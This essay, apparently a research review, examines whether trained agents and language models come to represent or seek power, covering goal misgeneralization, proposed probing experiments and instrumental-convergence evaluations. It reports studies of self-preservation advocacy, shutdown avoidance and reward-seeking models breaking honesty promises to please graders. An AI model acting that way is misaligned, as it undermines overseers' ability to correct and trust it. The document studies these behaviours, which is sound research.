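The right experiment would use an environment small enough to calculate power exactly. It could have two rooms with a locked door between them, a key, some wood, and a hatch to a cellar. If there are 40 cells, the door is open or shut, and the agent may carry the key and up to three pieces of wood, there are at most 640 states. Each goal is to reach a certain cell before a deadline, sometimes with a certain item. The experimenter can work backwards from the deadline to find the best possible chance of success for every state and goal, then average over goals to get the power of each state. This average should exclude goals that require wood. The experimenter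 should also measure how often each trained network succeeds, since skill affects which states give an agent the most power.

The comparison needs five kinds of network with the same architecture:

- Many-goal networks, which receive their goal at the start of each episode.
- Single-goal networks, which train on just one of those goals. They should learn from the same stored experience as the many-goal networks, because an agent with one goal would otherwise see less of the environment.
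- Untrained networks with random weights.
- Networks that predict random rewards under a fixed policy, which should learn the layout but have no reason to learn about power.
- Delayed-goal networks, which receive their goal only after a few steps. Like a taxi driver between fares, they must choose a good place to wait, so they have a reason to compute power. If a probe can't find power even here, the probe is probably at fault.

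Half of the many-goal networks should train mostly on goals in the left room, and half mostly on goals in the right. Each cell's power then differs between the two groups, even though the layout is the same. If a probe reads left-weighted power better from the first group and right-weighted power better from the second, it must be detecting more than the layout.

The experimenter must also separate power from simpler properties that usually accompany it. In some versions of the environment, wood should be useless, so that a full pack no longer means more power. Distance from the walls can also be separated from power, because the most powerful cell can be the doorway, which is right next to a wall. A probe should count as successful only if it predicts power better than a baseline given the wood count, the distance from the walls and the full map.

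Shaik and Venkataraman provide a further control by pairing each irreversible task with a reversible twin. In one task, a robot arm can push an object off a table and lose it, while in the twin a shelf catches the object within the arm's reach. The object leaves the table equally often in both. With the smallest safety margin, agents that trained without resets got stuck in 95% of runs on the irreversible task and never on the twin. In the two-room environment, the twin could have a ladder in the cellar, so that an agent that falls through the hatch loses time but few options. The network needs a sign of which version it is in, such as the colour of the hatch. Half of the networks should train with the colours swapped, so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting the colour.

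A cell's power doesn't change when the agent gets a new goal, but many of the network's activations do. The experimenter should therefore fit the probe while the network pursues some goals and test it on others, including goals the network never trained on. A probe that had only learned to read the value of the current goal would fail this test.

The next step is to intervene. This is easiest if the network stores separate numbers for each cell, as the Sokoban agents do, because the experimenter can then change the apparent power of one place without changing the rest. Suppose a delayed-goal agent stands at a fork. It could reach 12 of 16 equally likely goals in time from the left branch but only 4 from the right, so it should wait on the left. If the experimenter swaps the two power readings, the agent should wait on the right, and its success rate should fall from 75% to 25%.

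An agent that already knows its goal needs a different test. The experimenter could offer it two equally short routes, one through a powerful cell, and check whether swapping the readings reverses its preference. In a stricter version, the route through the powerful cell is too long for the deadline, so the agent can take it only by giving up its goal. In every case, random edits of the same size should have no such effect, and the swap should leave the wood count readable. The experimenter should also try several edit strengths and more than one way of locating power inside the agent, since the first probes in Sokoban missed much of the agent's plan for its own movements.

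| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Probes do as well on untrained or random-reward networks as on many-goal ones | The probe works out power from the layout, and many-goal training adds nothing |
| Probes do better on many-goal networks, but no better than the baseline with wood, walls and map | The networks encode properties that accompany power |
| Probes beat the baseline and match each network's own mix of goals, but edits have no effect | Power is encoded, with no sign that the network uses it |
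| Edits change where an agent waits or which of two equal routes it takes | Power is used |
| Agents miss deadlines to visit powerful cells, and stop doing so when an edit lowers the reading there | Power is sought |
| Probes succeed only on delayed-goal networks | Many goals are not enough if the agent always knows which one it has |
| Probes fail on every network | The method is too weak to decide |

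It seems most likely that probes will succeed only on delayed-goal networks. In that case, networks would learn about power because the goal is uncertain, and adding more goals would make little difference.

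## Whether useful means come to be valued for themselves

An agent could come to seek wood without representing power. If fetching wood comes before success under most training goals, training strengthens whatever in the network led to the fetching. The network may then keep fetching wood even when its goal doesn't require any, so a means has become an end. Unlike Bostrom's agents, it wouldn't need to work out that wood is useful, because training would build in the preference. Similarly, people like rich food without calculating how it helps them survive.

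### How a means could become an end

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, expect networks to learn goals that correlate consistently with reward. Many real tasks require resources, so training on them could repeatedly reinforce the goal of acquiring resources. The correlation needn't be perfect, because a network might learn the goal along with narrow exceptions for the few cases where it isn't rewarded.

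Suppose 90 of the 100 goals in a crafting game need wood. A network could learn to fetch wood by default and skip it only for the other ten. It would perform perfectly in training, and nobody would notice the default until the agent received a new goal that needed no wood. Most new goals might need wood anyway. Ngo and colleagues point out that whatever earns reward on many training tasks will probably be useful after training too, for much the same reasons, so it is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour whether an agent pursues a resource for its own sake.

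In *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, Alex Turner, who led the work on POWER and writes as TurnTrout, extends the argument from particular resources to power. Many tasks involve gaining power, so training an AI to complete them will reinforce its power-seeking actions many times. He sees "a decent chance" that the reinforced parts of the network will then prioritize the AI's own power, not only its user's. One reader replied that this still sounds like a means to an end, because the AI would merely be overusing a strategy that usually works.

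The disagreement is partly about how to define a final goal. Ngo and colleagues suggest a strict test, that the network pursues the goal even when it is useful for nothing else. A strong enough habit of overusing a strategy would also pass that test.

A bigger problem for TurnTrout's argument is the step from valuing many separate acts to valuing power in general. Fetching wood, picking up a key and walking to a junction can all raise an agent's power, but they look different and require different actions. Training could reinforce each separately and leave the network with several specific preferences and no general preference for power.

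There is also good reason to expect that a goal-conditioned agent would develop neither kind, because it knows its goal and can learn when wood helps and when it doesn't. In the crafting game, ten goals need no wood. With γ = 0.99, a ten-step detour to fetch wood cuts the return on those goals by about 10%, so training pushes the network to skip the detour for those goals. Adding more goals of this kind gives the network more chances to learn the difference. Ngo and colleagues themselves expect a wider range of tasks to remove many accidental correlations with reward, although they think the correlation between resources and reward might survive.

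Both expectations could be right, for different goal distributions. If every training goal needs wood, the network never encounters a case where fetching it is a mistake. If wood is always two steps away, the agent loses only 2% by fetching it needlessly, so the pressure to correct the mistake is weak. The number of goals probably matters less than how many of them don't need the resource and how much the agent loses by fetching it in those cases.

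If an agent favours wood even when wood doesn't affect whether it reaches its goal, that would suggest it has come to value wood for itself. Murphy's example, in which a critic gives wood a higher value when the goal is a pickaxe, isn't evidence of this, because the critic is correct that wood is useful for making one.

### Keys and chests

The best-known experiment of this type is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). The researchers placed an agent in mazes with keys and chests and rewarded it only for opening chests. The agent picks up any key it touches, and opening a chest uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. After training the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, the researchers put it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. They ran the experiment with ten random seeds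 and saw the same behaviour each time.

The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys could never open anything. Its average reward was much lower than in training. The keys it carries appear as small pictures in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect these pictures while chests remained unopened. Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

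Training allowed this because there were two chests for every key. Every key was useful, so "collect every key" worked as well as "collect as many keys as there are chests". The network never encountered more keys than chests, so training gave it no chance to learn when to stop collecting them. Langosco and colleagues add that keys may have been easier to learn about because the agent came across them more often than it earned rewards.

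The experiment shows that an agent can pursue a means beyond the point where it is useful. However, the agent had only one objective and received no goal as input. The researchers changed the ratio of keys to chests but kept the goal the same, so we can't infer from the result what an agent would do if some of its training goals had required keys and others had not.

It is also poor evidence for a general preference for power. Once the agent has a key for every remaining chest, another key doesn't let it open or reach anything more, so an agent that valued options would stop collecting. The pictures in the corner are an even clearer case, because the agent can't reach them and they would give it no new options if it could. The network had apparently learned to pursue something tied to how keys look, not to what they make possible.

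In two other experiments from the same paper, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps to reach a coin. When the coin was always at the far right of the training levels and was then moved elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made this mistake much rarer. This gives some support to the view that a few goals that don't involve wood would be enough to teach an agent when wood is useless.

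The other experiment is less encouraging. An agent trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze kept heading for that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese at random positions within a region around the corner, and made the region gradually larger. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, perhaps because it still worked fairly well when the cheese was nearby. A resource that helps with most goals, and does little harm when it doesn't help, would be a similar case.

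Langosco and colleagues also found that an agent's actor and critic can learn different things. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest value estimates when the agent was next to the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor walked through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the place the critic rated highest. An agent therefore might not collect wood that its critic overvalues, and might collect wood to which its critic assigns no value.

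*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a rebuilt version of the task, with mazes of 13 by 13 squares and up to ten keys and ten chests. It defines the suspected goal as a second reward function, which rewards keys as well as chests. In many mazes, an agent that maximised this reward would behave much like one that cared only about chests. The two differ clearly in most mazes with ten keys and three chests, where the key collector makes long detours and reaches the chests late. An experimenter who tested agents only in typical mazes could easily miss a preference for keys.

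### Preferences for shapes and colours

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) comes closer to training on many goals. Brown and Young trained agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Each of the 12 objects was a cross, plus, diamond or ring in black, red or blue. An agent earned 1 for reaching its object, which ended the episode, and lost 0.1 for every other step. The researchers first trained 12 agents on one object each. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy on a red or black object, which gave 108 agents including the original 12.

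In testing, every agent ran 100 episodes in each of 276 kinds of maze, which differed in the pair of objects they contained. Some of these objects had a colour or shape that no agent had trained on. The agents had no reason to be consistent in these mazes, since their training rewards gave no basis for choosing between two unfamiliar objects.

Their choices were still consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system used to rank chess players. They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict which object it would choose more often in the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the predictions were right 89.7% of the time. This figure comes from a larger set of about 300 agents, some of which had also trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. So an agent that preferred A to B and B to C would usually prefer A to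 C.

Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the red cross. This is less surprising given that the main set of agents never had another object in the maze during training, so a leftover preference for diamonds did not hurt their performance.

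Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features, such as "blue" and "diamond". Training on an object raises the values of its features until their sum reaches a fixed target. The full model lets the values of some features change faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another, but a simpler version shows how it works.

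Suppose the target is 1, all values start at 0, and every feature learns equally fast. Training on a blue diamond raises blue and diamond to 1/2 each. If the next object is a red cross, red and cross also rise to 1/2 each, and the values of blue and diamond don't change. If the next object is a blue cross instead, blue already supplies 1/2 of the target. The remaining 1/2 is split equally, so blue rises to 3/4 and cross to 1/4. The agents showed the same pattern when both stages shared a feature. The shared feature's value grew, and the new feature gained less than it otherwise would have.

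If the same rule held for a third object, a blue ring, blue would rise to 7/8 and ring would get 1/8. Whatever all the goals had in common would end up with nearly all of the value. This resembles the suspicion about wood, and it suggests how training on many goals could make matters worse. But it is an extrapolation, because Brown and Young trained their agents on at most two objects, one after the other. They also never told an agent which object to pursue, and a goal-conditioned agent given "blue ring" as an input could learn to look for exactly that.

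The full model, fitted to all the agents, correctly predicted which object an agent would prefer in 88% of cases, or 79% ignoring how often the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last stage scored 77% and 72%. A version that used both stages but not their order did nearly as well as the full model. So the set of objects an agent had trained on explained much more of its behaviour than their order did, although order mattered when the two objects shared a feature.

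Agents trained on objects with a greater variety of features also pursued more of the test objects. An agent that has learned to value red, blue, crosses and diamonds will find something it values in more objects, which explains the result more simply than an emerging general drive to pursue everything would.

None of these preferences can be a preference for power. The objects in these mazes don't open doors or help the agent to reach other objects, and touching one ends the episode. Touching a red cross or a black ring therefore leaves the agent with no options, so an agent that valued options would avoid both. The colours and shapes had also been part of the goal in training, never a means to it. The study shows that training can leave behind stable preferences that aren't needed to earn the current reward, but it doesn't show whether agents also come to prefer useful means in this way.

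The results suggest which means would be most likely to become valued for themselves. Crosses had the strongest effect on what the agents later pursued, and black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls were black too. Shape generally mattered more than colour. But colour mattered more in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which features come to matter therefore seems to depend on the network and the images. Wood and keys are easy to see, but the number of goals an agent could still reach is not visible on the screen, so a network would have to compute it before training could attach any value to it.

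Brown and Young used one type of network, one learning algorithm and one random seed per agent, so it isn't clear how far their findings extend.

### When the reward itself mixes means and ends

The agents in these experiments had correct rewards but learned something else from them. The reward itself can also be wrong, if its designers give credit for useful steps as well as for results. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a little credit for these steps can be disastrous.

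They start with a true reward r for each state and the value V* of each state. Here V* is the extra reward, compared with the long-run average, that the best policy can expect when it starts from that state. A faulty reward r̂ *conflates* the two if, apart from a change of scale and an added constant,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*,

where β is greater than 0 and at most 1. If β is small, r̂ is nearly the true reward, with a small bonus for being in a promising position.

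The example has three states. In the common state, the agent receives a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. If it succeeds, it moves to the instrumental state, where it receives a reward of −1 per step. From there it can stay or move to the terminal state, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state.

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full round lasts 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 99. That is about 0.97 per step, the best any policy can do. The instrumental state has a value about 97 higher than the common state, because the big reward is only one move away. If we count the value of the common state as 0 and set β to 0.05, the faulty reward for the instrumental state is 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 97, or about 3.9 per step. Under the faulty reward, a full round earns only about 1.02 per step. An agent that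 maximises the faulty reward will therefore stay in the instrumental state forever, at a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible.

With these numbers, any β above about 0.02 gives the same result. Marklund and colleagues prove that in the three-state example, however small the degree of conflation, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that is optimal for the faulty reward gets the worst possible true reward. The theorem covers only this example, but they expect similar failures wherever the agent can't return often to high-reward states but can easily remain in promising states with low reward.

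Conflation can arise when an AI learns its reward from people's choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike sweet food, or may be thinking of their health. A common method assumes that people choose by immediate reward alone. Marklund and colleagues consider people who compare single moves from the same state and also take into account where each move leads. They prove that, with unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the method learns V* plus a constant, so β is 1 and the means have entirely replaced the ends.

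They cite an earlier experiment in which this seems to have happened. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward had to use a ladder to reach a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. The agent received the learned reward for as long as it stayed on the rung, but it could complete the level only once.

The theorem describes the best policy for a misspecified reward. Marklund and colleagues didn't train a network for it or measure a drive inside one. The difference matters because training on a faulty reward makes the agent better at staying on the ladder. If the reward is correct but the network has acquired a preference of its own, training works against that preference whenever it does harm.

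For example, suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the agent acts as though it also earned 0.02 for every step on which it carries wood. With γ = 0.99, carrying wood forever is worth 0.02/0.01, or 2, so the agent would never finish. But then it would earn no reward in training, and training would weaken the preference as soon as the agent tried finishing. To survive training, a preference would have to be too weak to reduce reward much, or affect behavior only in situations that training left out, as with the surplus keys. Outside training, even a weak preference of this kind could do serious damage in an environment like the three-state example.

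### Separating a taste for keys from a taste for options

An experiment on this question needs a goal-conditioned agent, a resource that helps with most goals, and a second resource that also gives the agent more options but looks nothing like the first. For example, keys could open locked doors, and planks could bridge gaps in the floor. Most training goals would require a key, and a few would require a plank, so that the agent learned what planks do without often earning reward from them.

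In the test, the agent gets a goal that it can reach by a short, open path, and the episode ends when it arrives, so fetching anything on the way wastes time. The experimenter places either a key or a plank a few steps off the path. Half of the mazes have locked doors and gaps, and the other half have neither.

| What the agent has learned | Key, with locked doors | Key, no locked doors | Plank, with gaps | Plank, no gaps |
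|---|---|---|---|---|
| To fetch only what its goal needs | Ignores it | Ignores it | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| A taste for keys | Fetches it | Fetches it | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| A taste for options | Fetches it | Ignores it | Fetches it | Ignores it |

The agent must also show that it can fetch and use a plank when its goal requires one, since it might otherwise ignore planks because it lacks that skill. Training several groups of agents, with keys necessary for 50%, 90% or all of their goals, would show how often keys must be unnecessary to keep agents from valuing them for themselves. Training another group on a single goal that requires a key would show whether having many goals makes a difference.

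An agent could still produce the results in the bottom row of the table by learning two narrow rules, one for keys near locked doors and one for planks near gaps. A final test should therefore involve no objects. The agent could have two routes to its goal, with the shorter one passing through a gate that locks behind it and cuts off half the maze. If the agent took the longer route, understood how the gate worked, and had never met such a choice in training, neither rule could explain its behavior.

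## Evidence from language-model agents

Language models are hard to test on choices they have never met in training, because they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including game guides that advise players to pick up every key and essays about why an AI might seek power. They are still worth testing because they can take on a wider range of goals than any agent in the previous sections, and people already give them access to real computer systems.

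### A goal in the prompt

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To turn the model into an agent, a developer puts a goal and a description of the situation in the prompt, carries out the action given in the model's reply, and adds the result to the text. The model uses the same weights whether the prompt asks for a bug fix or a hotel booking, so it is a goal-conditioned agent, meaning that a single policy takes both the situation and the goal as input.

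Whether the model has the goal given in its prompt depends partly on what we mean by having a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent is directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues the goal helps to predict its behaviour. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and cheese is equally likely to be on either side. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores log 2, or 0.69, one that goes to it 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. We could similarly say that a model seeks power if assuming it tries to keep its options open helps to predict its choices, even after we account for the prompted goal.

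Finding a concept of power in a language model's activations would not show that many-goal training had put it there. The model first learns to predict human text, then to imitate example replies, and only then goes through reinforcement learning on many tasks, such as maths and programming problems. This last stage is a kind of many-goal training, but the model already has a concept of power by then. A maze agent, in contrast, can learn about power only from its experience in mazes.

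Training on text alone can also lead a model to argue for its own survival. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on single replies that explained why the model's continued operation mattered. They then tested the models in 36 conversations of up to eight turns. In one, the user repeatedly asked for a short note about an incident, and the model recommended keeping itself available during a system migration because of the troubleshooting context it had built up. A judge rated this 8 out of 10 for self-preservation and described it as clear advocacy without refusal or deception. The fine-tuning had not required the model to achieve anything that survival would help with.

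### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They asked it to move to a goal in square grids 7 to 15 cells wide, some empty and some full of walls. The model saw the whole grid as text, with one token per cell, and chose one step at a time. On the smallest grids, 97% of its moves were optimal, compared with 79% on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model did not seem to rely on quirks of particular layouts.

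The researchers trained probes on activations from just before and just after the model's reasoning. One probe used the activations and a cell's coordinates to predict whether the cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. A small neural network was right about 70% to 75% of the time before reasoning, while a linear probe was right only 39% of the time in a comparable test. The decoded maps showed roughly where the agent and the goal were, usually to within two steps, but were less reliable about walls. After reasoning, the maps' accuracy fell from 75% to 60%.

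Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves from its activations. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time with activations from before the model reasoned and 66.5% with activations from after. For sequences of five or more moves, the activations from before reasoning worked better, although the probe got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time, against 0.1% for guessing. Reasoning thus seems to shift what the activations represent from the general layout towards the next step. Power depends on the layout, so a probe for power would probably work better on activations from before the model reasons.

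Arghal and colleagues also worked out the best moves on the decoded maps. On average, 58% of the model's mistakes would have been correct moves if the decoded map had been accurate. They take this as evidence that many mistakes came from a poor picture of the grid rather than from a failure to pursue the goal. However, some mistakes would count as correct on an inaccurate map by chance, because there is often more than one good move.

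Their interventions were less successful. They replaced activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's choices only when they edited every layer at once, either at the tokens that described the grid or at the token just before the action. Editing a single layer had no effect at the kind of position where the probes had read the map, so the model may not use the copy of the map encoded there.

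None of these probes looked for power. The tests most relevant to it involved keys:

| Grid | What the model did |
|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way, and a key opens it | Reached the goal in 100% of runs |
| The key is there but the door is gone | Reached the goal in 98.9% of runs and picked up the key in 17% |
| Two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it | Picked up the key in 67.3% of runs |

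In the grids without a door, 75% of the model's non-optimal moves went towards the key. But only about 3% of all its moves were non-optimal, and the 75% figure is hard to interpret without knowing where the keys were. For example, if the goal is north-east of the agent and the key is south-west, the only non-optimal moves in an open grid are south and west, and both go towards the key. Every mistake would then count as attraction to the key, even if the model had ignored it.

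The grids with two paths provide better evidence. If the model had no other reason to prefer either path, it should have picked up the key about half the time. The model reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% in identical grids without a key, although its individual moves were slightly more accurate.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes interfered with the goal in the prompt. The prompt may have contributed by explaining what the symbols for keys and doors meant, which could reasonably suggest that these objects were part of the task.

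It seems more likely that the key distracted the model than that the model valued it as a resource. The model left the key behind in 83% of the runs without a door. A useless key, like the surplus keys in the chest mazes, would not attract an agent that valued options. To separate the explanations further, an experimenter could add a key that opens nothing and an object with a meaningless name that opens every door. A model distracted by familiar objects would go for the key, while one that valued access would go for the other object.

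### Estimating empowerment from transcripts

Researchers can also look for power in an agent's behaviour without deciding in advance which objects matter. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) developed a method for this, EELMA, in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. It uses transcripts of what an agent saw and did to estimate effective empowerment, which is how much information the agent's actions actually carry about its future.

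EELMA trains a separate network to score how well a later observation fits an earlier one. It does this once with the agent's action included and once without it, using the same kind of contrastive training as the critics described earlier. The difference between the two scores estimates

log [ P(later observation | current observation, action) / P(later observation | current observation) ].

Suppose agents on a login page later see the administrator's panel 25% of the time. If typing the correct password makes an agent certain to see the panel, that action makes the panel four times as likely and contributes 2 bits. The agent's effective empowerment is the average of these contributions over all moments. The network turns text into lists of numbers that reflect the text's meaning, so it can treat two descriptions of the same state as similar.

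Song and colleagues tested the method on text versions of a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi, where they could calculate true empowerment. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. But the estimates can be biased, because each of the two scores may contain an offset that does not depend on the later observation, and these offsets may not cancel. Some estimates are negative, which is impossible for true empowerment.

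Empowerment usually rose and fell with task success. When the researchers stopped instructing agents to reason step by step, empowerment in the gridworld fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, and rewards also fell. In three of the four kinds of website in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. Pooling the results for the whole benchmark lowered it to 0.39. On the shopping site, empowerment and reward were almost unrelated, perhaps because the agents could get around the site but had trouble reasoning about prices.

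Higher empowerment did not always accompany better performance. On a set of retail customer-service tasks, where every model succeeded less than 10% of the time, the smaller models had higher empowerment. They invented many different invalid commands and received many different error messages, so these commands carried information without achieving anything. Qwen2.5-32B also had fairly high empowerment but performed poorly when it was supposed to use a simulated copy of Reddit. In about 40% of its runs, it visited real websites. Song and colleagues attribute this to confusion between the copy and the real site.

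They also looked for the moments when empowerment was highest. In one experiment, agents had to find a username and password and log in before using an online shop's administration pages. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details had an average empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 bits for invalid ones. Most of the difference came from the password, which makes sense because a username alone doesn't give access.

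Logging in probably increased the agent's power, since administrator access helps with many different goals. But the agent needed that access for its task, and Song and colleagues point out that high empowerment does not necessarily mean an agent seeks power. EELMA also measures only behaviour, so it would give the same result for a model that represented its new access as an advantage and for one that simply followed the steps of its task. Its estimates could still help researchers decide which activations to examine, for example by comparing those just before and after a model logs in.

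### Progress is not power

Researchers have found a related quantity inside language models, an estimate of how well the current task is going. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for it in Qwen3-8B using 300 artificial conversations. In each, a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and is told only whether each attempt succeeded. The researchers used the first paragraph written after the player had worked out the rule, and subtracted the average activations before the dash from the average activations after it. They call the resulting direction in the model's activations the value axis. Researchers can measure how far activations point along a direction like this, or push them further along it, which is called steering.

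The value axis also worked outside the guessing game. On competition maths problems, the model's value along the axis dropped sharply just before it changed its approach with a word such as "Wait". The value was usually higher for correct code than for the same code with errors added. Steering the model towards high value made it backtrack less and write fewer comments in its code, and steering it towards low value had the opposite effect. By the standards of the earlier sections, this is good evidence that the model uses the information.

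Jiang and colleagues then trained 50 copies of the model to choose a particular word from a list. The chosen word had the highest value on the list in 21% of trials before training and 36% afterwards. When some of these copies were told to use the word in their variable names, they also wrote fewer comments, possibly because using it made them more confident. However, raising the value of an option in the user's message did not make the model choose it more often. The axis seems to track the model's confidence in what it is doing, not how desirable it finds something.

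Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, found a similar direction. They trained models in a maze of emoji with no obvious emotional meaning, rewarding them for reaching one emoji (a ruler) and punishing them for another (a card index). They extracted one direction from rewarded moves and one from punished moves. Steering with the punishment direction on unrelated tasks made models backtrack excessively, refuse requests and describe themselves negatively. Steering with the reward direction had the opposite effects.

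These directions had the same effects in models that had never trained in the maze, so reinforcement learning had apparently used an existing representation of how well things were going rather than creating one. The effects also largely persisted when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning. Discussing his summary of the work, *How's it going*, with a reader, Han said he didn't think the models liked the rewarded emoji outside the maze, although he had not studied this rigorously.

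Progress on a task is different from power. In the six-state maze, an agent told to reach the dead end X has succeeded once it arrives, but it can no longer go anywhere else. An agent given an impossible goal will fail even if it is at the junction, where it has the most options. The value axis resembles a critic's estimate for the current goal, while power is an average over many goals.

Jiang and colleagues' results on 55,000 real user prompts are consistent with this. The value axis was highest for narrow requests, such as extracting one number from a passage, and lowest for open-ended or politically sensitive ones, like "is Taiwan China?". A narrow request gives the model few options but a good chance of success.

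The value axis might still be useful for testing whether a model represents power. A researcher could tell a model that its task will arrive in the next message, and describe a computer to which it has either full access or almost none. If the model scored higher on the axis with full access, it might be estimating its prospects across the tasks it could receive.

### Directions built from statements about power

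Researchers could look for a representation of power directly with a common method called contrastive activation addition. They collect pairs of answers, one that expresses some attitude and one that doesn't, and average the differences between the model's activations for the two. For power, one answer might be "Yes, I would like more influence over people" and the other "No, I would not." Adding this average difference to the model's activations might well make the model say that it wants power.

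This would show that the direction affects how the model talks. The model doesn't gain or lose any options in either answer, so the method doesn't tie the direction to what the model can do. The direction may capture agreement, arrogance or the vocabulary of politics. It could activate strongly for a story about an ambitious king but might not activate at all for a working password. A direction for power in the sense used here should activate for the password even if nobody mentions power.

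Shutdown tests have the same limitation. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a small model must choose between the words KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. The researchers treat KEEP as resembling self-preservation, but they caution that it does not demonstrate that the model has a self-preservation objective.

Directions of this kind are also unreliable. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven types of prompt for constructing them. All seven increased the intended behaviour on average, but the effect varied widely between examples and was often the opposite of what was intended. Different prompts often produced different directions for the same behaviour. Steering worked better when the activation differences from different pairs were similar,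 and when the two kinds of answer were easy to separate in the activations. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) builds on this and examines whether such separation can predict which directions will work.

In his thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun used 36 multiple-choice datasets about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. He argues that steering fails when no single direction adequately represents the behaviour. Power could easily lack such a direction, since it depends on the situation and on a distribution of goals.

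### Before and after reinforcement learning

If training on many tasks makes models favour useful means, we might expect them to do so more after reinforcement learning than before it. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, using OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model received rewards for answers that a program could check. The researchers gave each copy the same 76 scenarios on topics such as avoiding shutdown, hacking and deception, and GPT-4o judged whether each reply showed instrumental behaviour.

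| Stage of training | Replies judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After imitating example replies | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferred and rejected replies | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate therefore rose before reinforcement learning began, peaked early in that stage and ended below where it had started. In a larger model from the same family, it fell from 35.5% after the imitation stage to 22.4% in the final model. Alparslan and colleagues did not test the stages in between.

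The peak is less certain than the final decline. Each scenario changes the rate by 1.3 percentage points, and a second judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the replies at step 200, compared with 88% for the final model. The decline is also smaller if we use the average score, which fell only from 0.30 to 0.22, instead of counting replies above a threshold. The researchers cut off replies after 1,024 tokens, so if the later copies reasoned longer, more of their replies may have ended before they proposed anything.

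The scenarios mostly measure what models write. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), which uses the same 76 scenarios, counts a reply as instrumental if it proposes or endorses such behaviour, whether or not the model could carry it out. Alparslan and colleagues note that a maths or programming problem gives a model little direct reason to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. The decline is thus compatible with models coming to favour whatever means their training rewards. A stronger test would compare training on such problems with training on tasks that require resources.

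Other kinds of reinforcement learning may have different effects. According to the Qwen3.5 study on shutdown, Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. This finding, too, was based on models' answers to questions.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) suggests that models may learn to value something else that all their training tasks share. The researchers took an early and a late copy of a model from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3. They fine-tuned each on invented documents to make it believe either that graders reward completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, or the reverse. They then measured how often it broke an explicit promise of honesty to complete a programming task. The late copy did so about 87% of the time when it believed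 graders rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it believed they rewarded honesty. The researchers see some evidence that this dependence on the grader developed during training.

Most goals in the crafting game require wood, but in this kind of training every task has a grader, so satisfying the grader leads to reward more consistently than acquiring any particular resource. A model that learned to satisfy the grader might behave badly to get a high score, but it would not necessarily value having options.

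### When a shortcut is useful

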